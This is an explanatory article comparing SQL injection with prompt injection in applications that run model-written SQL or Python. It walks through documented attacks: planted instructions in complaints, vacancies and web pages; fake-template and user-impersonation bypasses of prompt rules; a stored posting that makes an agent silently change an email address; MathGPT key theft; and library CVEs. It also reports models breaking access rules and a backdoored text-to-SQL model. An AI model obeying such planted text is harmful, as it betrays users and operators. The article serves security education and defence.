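# Running code that a language model wrote from untrusted text: the security risks and the comparison with SQL injection

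## Background: SQL injection, and programs that run what a language model writes

SQL injection is an attack on programs that use a database. Most such programs send their commands in SQL, a language for storing and retrieving records. The attack works when a program puts a visitor's text into a command and the database runs part of that text as instructions. The cause is simple, and programmers have had a reliable fix for many years.

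Some newer programs raise a similar worry. They ask a language model, a system that produces text by continuing the text it receives, to write code, and then they run that code. It may be a database query, a Python script, an operating system command or a correction to a source file. Before writing it, the model often reads material such as web pages, emails or customer records, some of which comes from strangers. A stranger who influences what the model reads may influence the code. Programmers noticed the resemblance to SQL injection early and named the new attack prompt injection after it. How far the resemblance goes matters in practice because it bears on whether an equally good remedy can exist.

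### A login query, and an input that changes it

Suppose a web site keeps its customers in a database table called users. A visitor types a name and a password, and the program looks for a matching row. Halfond, Viegas and Orso, in *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey from 2006, use a page of this kind as their example. Slightly shortened, it assembles its query by joining pieces of text:

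```
query = "SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='" + login + "' AND pass='" + password + "'"
```

The single quotation marks tell the database where each value begins and ends. When a visitor named doe enters the password secret, the database receives this:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pass='secret'
```

If both conditions hold for some row, the database returns doe's accounts and the program displays them. If the database returns no rows, the program refuses the login.

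Another visitor leaves the password empty and types `' or 1=1 --` as the name. The program joins the pieces exactly as before:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='' or 1=1 -- ' AND pass=''
```

The first character of the input closes the quotation the programmer opened, so the database no longer treats what follows as part of a name. It reads `or 1=1` as a further condition, which every row satisfies because one always equals one. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the database ignores the password check. It returns every account in the table, and the program lets the visitor in because it only tests whether any rows came back.

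The database correctly executed a valid query. The fault lies in the program, which combined the programmer's command and the visitor's value into one string, so that only punctuation separated them. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, locates the fault in the same place. Besides logging in falsely, attackers have used SQL injection to read, alter and delete records and, on some database servers, to run operating-system commands. MITRE also describes a 2008 episode in which a single attack string worked against many different programs and compromised a large number of web servers.

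Programmers first tried to make input safe by escaping it, which meant doubling each single quotation mark so that SQL would treat it as an ordinary apostrophe. Escaping fails if a programmer forgets a field. It also doesn't help where a query expects a number, because numbers aren't enclosed in quotation marks and an attacker can add SQL without typing one. Lists of forbidden words and characters work less well still. MITRE considers them full of loopholes, and a site that removes apostrophes will record the wrong name for a customer called O'Reilly.

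The remedy that lasted leaves the input alone and changes how the program sends it. In a parameterised query the programmer fixes the structure first, with placeholders where the values will go, and hands over the values separately:

```
query = "SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login = ? AND pass = ?"
cursor.execute(query, [login, password])
```

The order of events explains the protection. The database parses the text with the question marks in it and settles what the query is: one table, two comparisons, both of which must hold. Only then does it take the values. By the time the visitor's characters arrive, no parsing remains in which an apostrophe could close anything. If the visitor enters `' or 1=1 --` again, the database looks for a customer whose name consists of exactly those characters and finds none. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit organisation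 for software security, puts this technique first among its recommended defences. (Some database drivers, the libraries through which programs reach a database, imitate the procedure by quoting the values themselves and sending one string. Safety then rests on the driver's quoting, though the programmer still never joins the strings by hand.)

This guarantee covers only values. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column or for the direction of a sort, so OWASP advises that the program choose those from a fixed list of its own. A parameterised query also does not stop a visitor from reading someone else's data by submitting, for example, another customer's account number, if the program's own database account is allowed to read that data. But the guarantee holds for every possible input, so no login name can change the structure of that query.

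### Values that wait in the database

The hostile text need not act on arrival. Anley (2002), in *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications*, described an attack in two stages, now usually called stored or second-order injection. An attacker registers on a site under the name `admin'--`. The program escapes the apostrophe correctly, and the database stores the name as a harmless string. Some time later the attacker changes his password. The program fetches the stored name, assumes that anything already in its own database is safe, and joins it into a new command:

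```
UPDATE users SET pass='newpwd' WHERE login='admin'--' AND pass='oldpwd'
```

The stored apostrophe closes the quotation after "admin", and the hyphens comment out the check of the old password. The database then changes the administrator's password to one the attacker knows.

Halfond and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to find because the text enters at one point and causes damage at another. A programmer who examines the registration page will see correct code. Anley adds that the text may not have come through the web site, since an application may also store incoming email or an error log that outsiders can partly control. Parameterising the second command would have stopped the attack. A programmer cannot tell who wrote a value just because it is in their own database.

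The earliest public description of SQL injection appears to be *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in issue 54 of the hacker magazine *Phrack*, dated 25 December 1998. Its pseudonymous author did not yet have the name "SQL injection" and wrote of people who "piggyback SQL commands" onto a site's own statements. He had tested only Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 and asked readers whether other products were vulnerable too. According to him, a colleague had reported the matter to Microsoft, which answered that it was not a problem. The article already contained most of what later guides would teach. It showed that doubling the quotation marks did not protect numeric fields, and it recommended, as the best protection, routines stored on the database server that receive the visitor's text as parameters. This protection was not widely adopted until much later.

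### What a language model receives

A database can keep commands and values apart because its designers gave it a grammar for commands and a separate way to accept values. A language model has only one input, a single text in which the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents it has fetched and the results of earlier steps. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the resulting sequence is the model's context. The model uses the context to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

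Modern chat systems do add markers to show where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins, and their makers train the models to give instructions more weight than quoted material. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. They shift the probabilities. They do not fix in advance what a later passage is allowed to do, as the parsing of a parameterised query does. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". (He goes on to argue that the comparison in his title is itself dangerous, because it leads people to expect an equivalent cure.)

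So when a document in the context contains an instruction, the model receives it in the same form as the developer's instructions. The model will often treat it correctly, as text to summarise or count, but it will sometimes act on it, and nothing in the structure of the input determines which it will do.

### From a request to a running program

A code-generating pipeline, meaning a system that has a model write code and then runs or keeps that code, goes through four steps.

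1. It collects the context: instructions, the user's request, and whatever records, files or search results seem useful.
2. The model generates code from that context.
3. The system passes the code to a sink, the component that interprets it, such as a database engine, a Python interpreter or a command shell.
4. The system returns the result to the user or to the model, or it stores the result or the code for later use.

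Take a manager at a mail-order firm who asks an assistant to chart customer complaints by month. The assistant has access to a file of complaints. To learn what the columns contain and how the firm writes its dates, it copies the first few rows into the context along with the manager's request. The model then writes a short Python program, of which the essential part might be this:

```
complaints = pandas.read_csv("complaints.csv", parse_dates=["received"])
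complaints["received"].dt.to_period("M").value_counts().sort_index().plot(kind="bar")
```

The interpreter runs it, and the manager gets a bar chart.

Suppose one of the sampled complaints starts with a late parcel and ends with a sentence addressed to any AI system that may be handling the file. According to that sentence, the program that produces reports for this firm must also send a copy of the customer list to an outside address. The model may ignore this. If it doesn't, it writes a program that draws the chart and includes a few extra lines that send the list. Python runs the whole program with whatever access the assistant has. The manager sees the chart she asked for, so she may not notice that the list was sent.

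The complaint contained no Python, so a filter that searched customer messages for code would have found nothing. In the login example, the hostile input was itself SQL and passed unchanged from the web form to the database. Here, the customer said in English what they wanted, and the model wrote the code to do it. The interpreter receives a valid program written entirely by the model, with nothing to show which lines came from the manager's request and which from the customer's sentence.

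The example also closely resembles second-order injection. The complaint sat in the firm's records until someone made a request that used it. The web form that accepted it may have had no flaws, and may even have used a parameterised query, which would have protected the database while preserving the sentence word for word for the model to read.

Most untrusted text (text that someone other than the system's owner or its authorised user could have written) enters at the first step. Customer records, web pages and emails are the obvious sources, but file names, column headings and comments in source code can also contain it. The third step needs some care too, because the running program opens data itself. The two lines above read every complaint in the file, including those the model never saw. This is harmless as long as the program only counts dates, but a generated program that joined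 the complaints into an SQL command would be open to SQL injection as well as the new vulnerability.

In the fourth step, many assistants feed the program's output back to the model so that it can correct an error or check its own chart. If the program prints some complaints, or stops with an error message that quotes one, a stranger's text enters the context even though the assistant had left it out at the start. An assistant that works in several rounds therefore has to be watched in each round. If the firm saves the generated program and runs it every month, a complaint that the model read once can still have effects long after it has left the context.

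### How prompt injection got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted several short experiments with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers as a paid service. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a phrase he had chosen. The model output the phrase, even when he put a warning before the text that it might contain such a trick. The next day the programmer Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security vulnerability and proposed calling it "prompt injection".

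Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because developers wrote a fixed instruction, appended the user's text and sent off the combined string, which is how the vulnerable login page builds its query. He pointed to parameterised queries as the known remedy for SQL injection and wished for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. He wrote that he had no idea how feasible that was. He had also been giving GPT-3 a database schema and having it turn plain-English questions into SQL, and he warned that untrusted input in such a prompt could have dangerous results.

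The first attempted fixes did not work. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the instruction and the input, but it still followed instructions in the input field. Goodside suggested quoting the user's text as a data file would, but someone soon got past this with an input that imitated the end of the quoted passage and the start of a new task. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, contrasted the new problem with SQL injection, which he knew how to prevent. By April 2023 he thought that parameters for prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

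Prompt injection was discovered a few months before it was named. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company, an AI safety startup, found the weakness in tasks where GPT-3 had to classify texts. It reported the finding privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and made the report public on 22 September, after the subject had reached the news. A day later, Jon Cefalu, the Preamble researcher involved, claimed the discovery in a comment on Schneier's blog post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). This chronology is the company's own, but Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same one.

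By then people had already used the attack on a public system. In mid-September, Twitter users found that they could redirect an automated account run by Remoteli.io, a job-listing site, which used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down. The attack caused only embarrassment, because the bot could do nothing except write tweets. MITRE has since given prompt injection its own entry in the catalogue that includes SQL injection. The entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's directives.

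### When the attacker is somewhere else

In these early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. By 2023 companies had begun to connect models to search engines, mailboxes and code editors. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model would later fetch while working for somebody else. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. The customer's complaint is one example. Another is a case David C describes, in which an applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the employer's screening system to approve him for interview.

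Greshake and colleagues describe several ways the planted text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a public web page, where a search may retrieve it. The researchers found that the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open, also picked up instructions that the user could not see. An attacker can also put the text in a public code repository, where a code-completion tool reads it along with the rest of the code, or email it to a mailbox that a model processes. It can also be hidden in a snippet that people copy from the attacker's site and paste into a chatbot.

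Two of their variations are directly relevant to generated code. A short planted sentence can tell the model to fetch longer instructions from another source, so the text that first enters the context may look almost harmless. Or the sentence can ask the model to run a small Python program whose output is the real instruction. The attacker can then encrypt that instruction so that a filter inspecting incoming text cannot read it. This attack uses the sink at the pipeline's third step to produce hostile text, which the fourth step carries back into the context.

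The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built on GPT-4. These examples are better evidence that such attacks were possible on the products of early 2023 than of how often they would succeed. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its comparison between a model processing retrieved text and a computer executing arbitrary code. The comparison is loose for a chatbot that only answers questions, but nearly literal for an assistant that reads the text, then writes a program and runs it.

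### Who is attacking whom

Discussions of model-written code often run together problems that have different culprits and call for different measures.

A model can write insecure code even when nobody is attacking it and its context contains no hostile text. For example, a programmer asks for a login page, and the model builds the SQL query by joining strings, as much older example code does. Once the page goes live, it is open to ordinary SQL injection, and the usual defences apply, such as review, testing, automatic scanners and parameterised queries. Because nobody is steering the model toward such mistakes, the average rate at which it makes them is a fair guide to the risk. This is not true when an attacker can search for an unusual input that succeeds and then use it every time.

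A user can also attack a system through its own input box. Goodside's experiments worked this way, and real cases include the tweets to the Remoteli.io bot and the first public exploit of an application that ran model-written code. The user's gain depends on whose access the generated program has. He gains little if it runs on his own laptop among his own files, but he may gain a great deal if it runs on the operator's server and can reach the operator's passwords and other customers' records. The operator is the victim here, and can at least treat all user input with suspicion.

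In the complaint example, the operator and the user are both honest. The attacker wrote a message weeks ago and has no access to the assistant. The generated program runs with permissions that the firm granted for the manager's benefit. The manager cannot protect herself by wording her request more carefully, because nothing was wrong with it. The operator cannot simply distrust the material either, because the assistant has to use it to do the job.

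The same sentence can move from one of these situations to another. A customer who types it into a firm's support chatbot is attacking through his own input, but if the firm stores the conversation and the manager's assistant reads it a month later, he is then a third party. A third party may also want something less visible than a stolen list, such as a program that works properly but contains a weakness he can use later. A model may write identical code by mistake, so an investigator would need to know what the model had read beforehand to tell whether the weakness was deliberate.

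## Database queries written by a model

The attack most similar to SQL injection targets programs in which a model writes SQL. Companies build these text-to-SQL programs so that people who don't know SQL can query a database in ordinary language. Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) studied what a hostile user can do with such a program in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, and introduced the term prompt-to-SQL injection for an input that causes a model to write a harmful database query.

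For their experiments, the researchers built a small job-posting site with two database tables, one for users and one for vacancies. Visitors could post a vacancy through a web form and ask questions of a chatbot, which combined GPT-3.5 with version 0.0.189 of LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so the model was the only safeguard for the data. The researchers concede that this setup was naive, but they chose it to find out how much protection the model could provide by itself.

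### From question to query to answer

LangChain inserts the visitor's question into a prepared text, the prompt template. The template tells the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL (the database program on the test site), lists the tables and columns, and limits the number of rows to fetch. It also sets out a format with four labelled fields: Question, SQLQuery, SQLResult and Answer. The visitor's question comes at the very end, and the model's task is to continue from there. When someone asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, the model fills in the SQLQuery field with something like this:

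```
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London' ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain stops the model when it starts to write the next label, SQLResult, because the model would otherwise make up the results. LangChain then runs the query, adds the rows from the database under that label, and sends the whole text back to the model, which writes the answer.

LangChain runs whatever the model puts in the query field without checking it. It also places the rows a query returns in the same text as the developer's instructions, so a job vacancy written by a stranger enters the model's context whenever a query fetches it.

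The library offered this chatbot in two forms. The simpler one, called a chain, runs one query for each question. The other, called an agent, can run several and reads each result before choosing its next step. An agent can answer harder questions, but it can also write a query after reading a stranger's text.

### Asking in plain English

The first three attacks used the template as LangChain supplied it. In one, the visitor typed an SQL command that deletes the users table, and the chatbot passed it on to the database. In another, he asked in English for a change to somebody else's phone number, and the model wrote the UPDATE statement. In the third, he asked for the contents of the users table and received everyone's contact details. The researchers repeated each attack 30 times against both forms of the chatbot, and it succeeded every time.

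The second and third of these contain no syntactic trick. Unlike the attacker at the login page, the visitor doesn't need to know any SQL. He asks for what he wants, and the chatbot gets it using the full privileges of the site's database account. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges induces it to use them on his behalf. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) applies the term to some applications of this type. The paper argues that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts whatever the model produces, rather than creating the underlying weakness itself.

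Parameterised queries don't help against such a request, because the model itself writes the structure of the query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, nevertheless lists them among the countermeasures to malicious generated queries, along with read-only execution and output checks. They are useful if the developer writes the queries and the model supplies only the values, but that gives up most of what people want from text-to-SQL. Traditional tools for detecting SQL injection have a similar problem. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the later conference version of the study, that the model writes a complete, ordinary statement, so these tools have no foreign fragment to flag.

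### Rules written into the prompt

The researchers also tried telling the model what it must not do, as a developer who saw these results probably would. They first added a rule to the template that allowed only SELECT statements, which read data, and told the model to write REFUSE in the query field if anyone asked for a change. This stopped a visitor who simply told the model to ignore its instructions and delete the table.

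The restriction didn't stop a visitor who imitated the template. He typed a forbidden request, then a fake record of the chatbot carrying it out (query, empty result and confirmation, each under the proper label), then the same request again, word for word. The model continued the pattern and produced the forbidden query. The visitor could fake the record because the labels are ordinary text that anyone can type. According to Pedro and colleagues, the attack worked consistently as long as the two copies of the request were identical.

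The second rule, meant to protect privacy, told the model to return only the logged-in user's data, and the application inserted that user's number into the template. When user 1 asked for the email address of user 2, the model wrote a query that required the user number to be both 2 and 1, which no row can satisfy. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2 now and asked for "his" address, the model wrote a query for user 2's address. The application had the user's real identity from the login, but it passed this to the model only as text in the prompt, which the user could contradict with his own text.

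Both attacks succeeded in every repetition, against the chain and against the agent. The researchers first searched for an input that worked, then ran it 30 times with the model set to choose the most likely continuation almost every time. The 100% rate therefore means that an attacker who has found a working input can rely on it, but it doesn't measure how many attempts he will need to find one. The conference version gives some indication of that. The researchers collected 361 prompts that people had directed at the example site, and 75 of them, about one in five, achieved an attack on a restricted prompt.

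### Instructions stored in a vacancy

The remaining two attacks, like second-order SQL injection, start from text stored in the database. In the first, an attacker posted a vacancy whose description contained an instruction for the model to answer that there were no vacancies. When another visitor asked about the vacancies, the model wrote a correct query, read the description among the results, and replied that there were none. This worked every time against the chain and in 60% of attempts against the agent, which otherwise left the planted entry out or listed it with the rest. The attack makes the answer false but leaves the query unchanged, so strictly speaking it is not SQL injection.

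The other attack changes the database. The attacker planted a job description that imitated the end of the agent's work on one question and the start of a new one, a request to replace a certain user's email address with the attacker's. The description also included instructions to return to the original question afterwards and leave this posting out of the answer. When a visitor asked for the job descriptions, the agent fetched them, ran the UPDATE, fetched them again, and gave a normal-looking reply, so the visitor had no reason to suspect anything. The attacker could then use the site's password recovery to take over the victim's account.

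This attack succeeded against the agent in every repetition. It can't work against the chain, because the chain runs its only query before it reads the posting.

### Other models, and applications by other developers

The researchers repeated the attacks with six more models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They left out the three attacks on the unmodified template because these worked trivially everywhere. They couldn't test some combinations because Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run as agents, and Tulu also performed poorly as a chain. In all the other combinations, both attacks on the prompt's rules succeeded, as did the attack that produced a false answer about vacancies.

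The stored attack on the email address gave more mixed results. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna carried it out completely. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then either mentioned the change in their answer or kept repeating the UPDATE without ever answering. The researchers attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions and don't believe these models detected the attack. They couldn't reproduce the attack on GPT-4, according to their table of results. (In the text, they name the impersonation of another user as the attack that failed on GPT-4, but the next sentence is about the changed email address, so the table is probably right.) GPT-4 was generally the hardest model to manipulate and needed more elaborate prompts. By the conference version of the paper, the researchers had made the email attack work on it as well.

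That version also repeated the experiments with a newer LangChain and with LlamaIndex, a competing library. To test applications other than their own test site, the researchers hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications installed on isolated machines. Each analyst had at most three hours per application. There were 23 possible combinations of attack, application and model, and the analysts succeeded in 22. The attack on the email address failed against one application running GPT-3.5. That application sometimes stopped with an unrelated error, but the attack also failed whenever it ran normally. None of the five applications had privacy rules of the kind that the impersonation attack had defeated, so these tests didn't cover such rules.

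Some attacks were impossible because of an application's design, whatever query the model wrote. Dataherald's own code blocked any query that writes to the database. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so the attack on the email address could not work.

The researchers also trained a small model to generate attack prompts and gave it 40 tries at each of the 23 combinations. It succeeded in 11, nine of them against GPT-3.5. A fairly crude tool could already find some of these attacks automatically, though it did much worse than the two analysts.

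### Four defences

To test defences, Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application with about two million product reviews. They reproduced all seven attacks, placing the stored instructions in reviews, and then switched on four defences. The table combines success rates from the job site with results from the bookshop.

| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
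|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Change another user's record | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Read out the users table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
| Write to the database despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
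| Stored text falsifies an answer | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Stored text causes a change of email address | Not possible | 100% | Database permissions, guard model |

The first defence uses the database's own permissions. The application opens two connections, one with full rights for its ordinary work and a read-only one for the chatbot. An attacker may still persuade the model to write a DELETE statement, but the database will reject it. This adds almost no delay. It also covers wordings that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

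Permission to read a table, however, usually covers everyone's rows. The paper treats this as a limit of database permissions in general, but PostgreSQL can also restrict access to individual rows. To do so, it needs the identity of the user making the request, which a chatbot that connects under one shared account doesn't provide.

Query rewriting supplies the missing restriction outside the database. The developer lists the sensitive tables and a condition for each, such as that the user number must match that of the logged-in user. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of the generated SQL, then replaces every mention of such a table with a smaller query that applies the condition first. Suppose that user 1 has again convinced the model that he is user 2, and the model writes this:

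```
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2
```

After rewriting, the database receives a nested query:

```
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 1
) AS users_alias
WHERE user_id = 2
```

The database evaluates the inner SELECT first and obtains only user 1's row. The outer query then looks for user 2 in that result and finds no match. A request for all email addresses would return only the visitor's own. The user number in the inner query comes from the login, so nothing the visitor tells the model can change it. Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The method is reliable only if the parser recognizes every way of referring to a protected table and the developer lists every table that needs protection.

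With preloading, the application fetches the logged-in user's data before the conversation starts and places it in the prompt, which added about 0.7 milliseconds. The chatbot then has no reason to query the users table, and a careful developer would also remove its permission to do so. This works for a name, an address and a few recent orders. Larger amounts of data make each request slower and more expensive, and eventually no longer fit in the prompt.

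None of these three defences prevents the false answer, because that attack needs no forbidden query. The researchers used a second model to guard against it. The guard checks the rows the database returns for signs of an attack. If it flags them, the application stops before the main model sees them. The guard has no access to the database, so an attacker who fools it gains nothing from it directly. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, which increased response time by 8% to 20%.

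The guard is only a partial defence because it is itself a language model reading the attacker's text. A posting can be written to deceive both the guard and the chatbot, and its developers call the method a best effort. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), an article for practitioners, reports that a later guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, which means it missed about five. An attacker who can post as many vacancies as he likes needs only one to get through.

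Among its four defences, the conference version of the paper replaces database permissions with a filter that allows only SELECT statements, because the defences were meant to be built into LangChain and permissions belong to the database. For a developer who controls the database, the filter is a poor substitute. It has to predict from the text of a query what the query will do, and the paper mentions recorded vulnerabilities in which attackers got past supposedly read-only tools. Using both permissions and a filter makes more sense.

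### Newer models and newer tests

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily an attacker can manipulate a current model. More recent evidence suggests that models have become harder to manipulate, but it does not suggest that a model alone can keep a database secure.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that analyse company data by writing SQL and Python. One attack plants malicious SQL in table cells or column comments, where the agent may pick it up and include it in a query. On DB-GPT, an open-source framework, this attack succeeded in 48% of attempts with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each figure is based on only 25 attempts, so the two highest differ by a single success. The paper counts any unauthorised effect as a success,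 even one confined to a single answer.

The 100% and 48% figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier team reported inputs that it already knew to work, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance and didn't adjust them after seeing results, although a real attacker can.

These tests also include a newer form of claiming to be another user, in which the attacker stores a false statement about identity or access rights in the data and hopes that the agent will act on it. This never worked with Sonnet 4.6, but it worked in 16% of attempts with GPT-5.2 and 24% with DeepSeek V3.2. Wang and colleagues also found that many agents still connect to the database through one shared account with broad rights, much as the 2023 chatbot did.

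Two commercial services that the team tested in May 2026 resisted planted SQL better. The planted SQL never succeeded on Databricks, where the agent often cited the policy it had to follow, and it succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery. But when the attackers supplied a document with a misleading calculation rule or a forged policy, both services produced a figure close to the one the attackers wanted in at least 80% of attempts. Database permissions do not prevent this kind of attack.

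Rules in the prompt are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) gave models ordinary questions and told them which columns the person asking was allowed to use. On three collections of increasing difficulty, GPT-5 wrote queries that broke these rules for 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of all questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Some models specialised in SQL did far worse, including one that broke the rules for 65% of the questions in the middle collection. Violations became more common as queries combined more tables. Sometimes a model applied the rule correctly in its reasoning and then wrote the forbidden query. The study leaves enforcement to the database, and its results support doing so.

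Restricting access by table, column or row does not prevent every harmful query. Wang and colleagues describe an analyst who may see tax totals but not individual records. He asks for the total over all regions, then for the total without a region that contains only one taxpayer. Both queries are permitted, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals what that person paid. A query that only reads data can also take far too long to run. In one test, an agent combined every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, and the agent stopped responding for half an hour. A read-only account would have allowed this query. The developer needs separate limits on running time and on what a series of answers may disclose.

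An attacker may also have tampered with the model itself. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of natural-language interfaces to databases, describes TrojanSQL, an attack that hides a backdoor in a text-to-SQL model so that the model adds hostile conditions or extra queries to its SQL. A rule in the prompt does little to stop a model that was trained to write hostile SQL. Permissions and query rewriting still apply, because they act on the finished query.

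Neither of them stops stored text from misleading a model that reads the results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a more drastic design in which no model sees the database's contents. Instructions planted there then have no model to influence, although the system's tables and charts can still show data to someone who shouldn't see it.

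## Applications that run model-written programs

A developer can limit a database query in advance, for example by giving the chatbot a read-only account. A Python program is harder to limit. It runs with the permissions of the process that starts it, so on a web server it can usually read the application's files, start other programs and open network connections. An attacker who gets a model to write such a program can run their own code on someone else's computer, which security engineers call remote code execution.

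Developers took this risk because the programs were useful. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, but it could often write a few lines of Python that calculated the answer correctly. Models could also write code to filter a table or draw a chart. The simplest way to offer such features was to run whatever the model wrote.

### MathGPT

MathGPT was a public web application that used GPT-3 to answer maths questions. A visitor typed a question in English, GPT-3 turned it into a Python program, and the server ran the program and displayed the code and the answer. AVID's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how a researcher attacked the application. PromptRiskDB's record of the same title identifies the researcher as Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp and classes the attack as an exercise.

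He tried several ways of overriding the application's instructions until GPT-3 wrote programs that had nothing to do with maths. He used these programs to read the server's environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often keep passwords and keys there to avoid writing them into the source code. MathGPT's variables included the key that identified it to OpenAI as a paying customer. MITRE points out in its summary of the case that anyone who held that key could have used GPT-3 at MathGPT's expense. The researcher also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to others.

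Willison (2023) posted a statement on 3 February from someone who had just obtained the key of a "very well known GPT-3 application" by prompt injection. The person didn't name the application, but the description fits MathGPT. They blamed running parts of the model's response directly, for example with Python's `eval` function, which executes text as code.

The teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform it ran on, made the stolen key useless by replacing it and began to filter certain prompts. The filter was a weaker measure because very different requests can lead a model to write the same program, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (RCE stands for remote code execution). AVID's entry lists no change to the design, in which the server ran whatever GPT-3 wrote.

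A generated program could do more damage than stealing a key. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, also gives the example of a maths application, and suggests that the generated program might encrypt a connected database or send its contents to the attacker.

### Four libraries that ran the model's code

Many developers use a library to connect a model to an interpreter, so a weakness in the library can affect every application built on it. Liu, Deng and colleagues examined 11 such libraries and agent programs. Four of them show how much the designs differed. In each case the untrusted text was a user's question and the sink was a Python interpreter. The CVE numbers below are identifiers from a public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities.

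LangChain, the library behind the job-site chatbot, ran model-written Python programs without any check. Its PALChain component did this to answer questions (CVE-2023-36095), and three other components did it to answer questions about tables of data (CVE-2023-39659). An attacker only had to ask the application to run a piece of code. Both vulnerabilities have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

LlamaIndex had a similar component for tables, also without checks (CVE-2023-39662). Its developers released a fix, but the researchers got around it through a third-party library that the generated code could still use. If such a library has loaded Python's operating-system functions, a program that can use the library can reach those functions too. The developers would also have had to restrict everything that the permitted libraries made available.

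PandasAI, which also answers questions about tables, already had a sandbox that allowed only certain keywords and functions. It also placed each question inside a long prompt describing the table and the expected output, and the model often failed to produce the malicious code. The researchers suggest that the long prompt drew the model's attention away from the short attack, though safety training may also have played a part. To succeed, they had to combine a more insistent request with Python code that used the language's internal features to get around the list of forbidden terms (CVE-2023-39660 and CVE-2023-39661). Another flaw needed no such code because the sandbox let programs read and write files (CVE-2023-40976).

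Vanna is a text-to-SQL library that also has the model write Python code to chart the results. A developer who gave its database account read-only access would have protected the database but not the Python interpreter. The security company JFrog reported this flaw as CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu, the first author of the study, found it independently and received a second number, CVE-2024-5826, so a count of CVE numbers can include the same flaw twice.

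Eight of the 11 projects answered the researchers within a day or two, but fixes often took a long time. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Streamlit added warnings about functions that execute code. These warnings may help developers of new applications, but they don't protect applications that are already running.

### Finding the path from a question to an interpreter

An analyst can find ordinary injection flaws by tracing a visitor's text through a program, from the form where it enters to the sink, where it could be executed. The analyst can't trace text this way through a language model, because the model outputs different text, which nobody can determine from the input without running the model.

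LLMSmith, a tool built by Liu, Deng and colleagues, avoids the problem by analysing only the ordinary code around the model. It starts with functions that execute code, such as Python's `exec`, and traces the chain of callers back to a function meant for application developers. The researchers then check by hand whether a user's text can pass through that chain to the function that executes code, assuming that the user can influence what the model writes.

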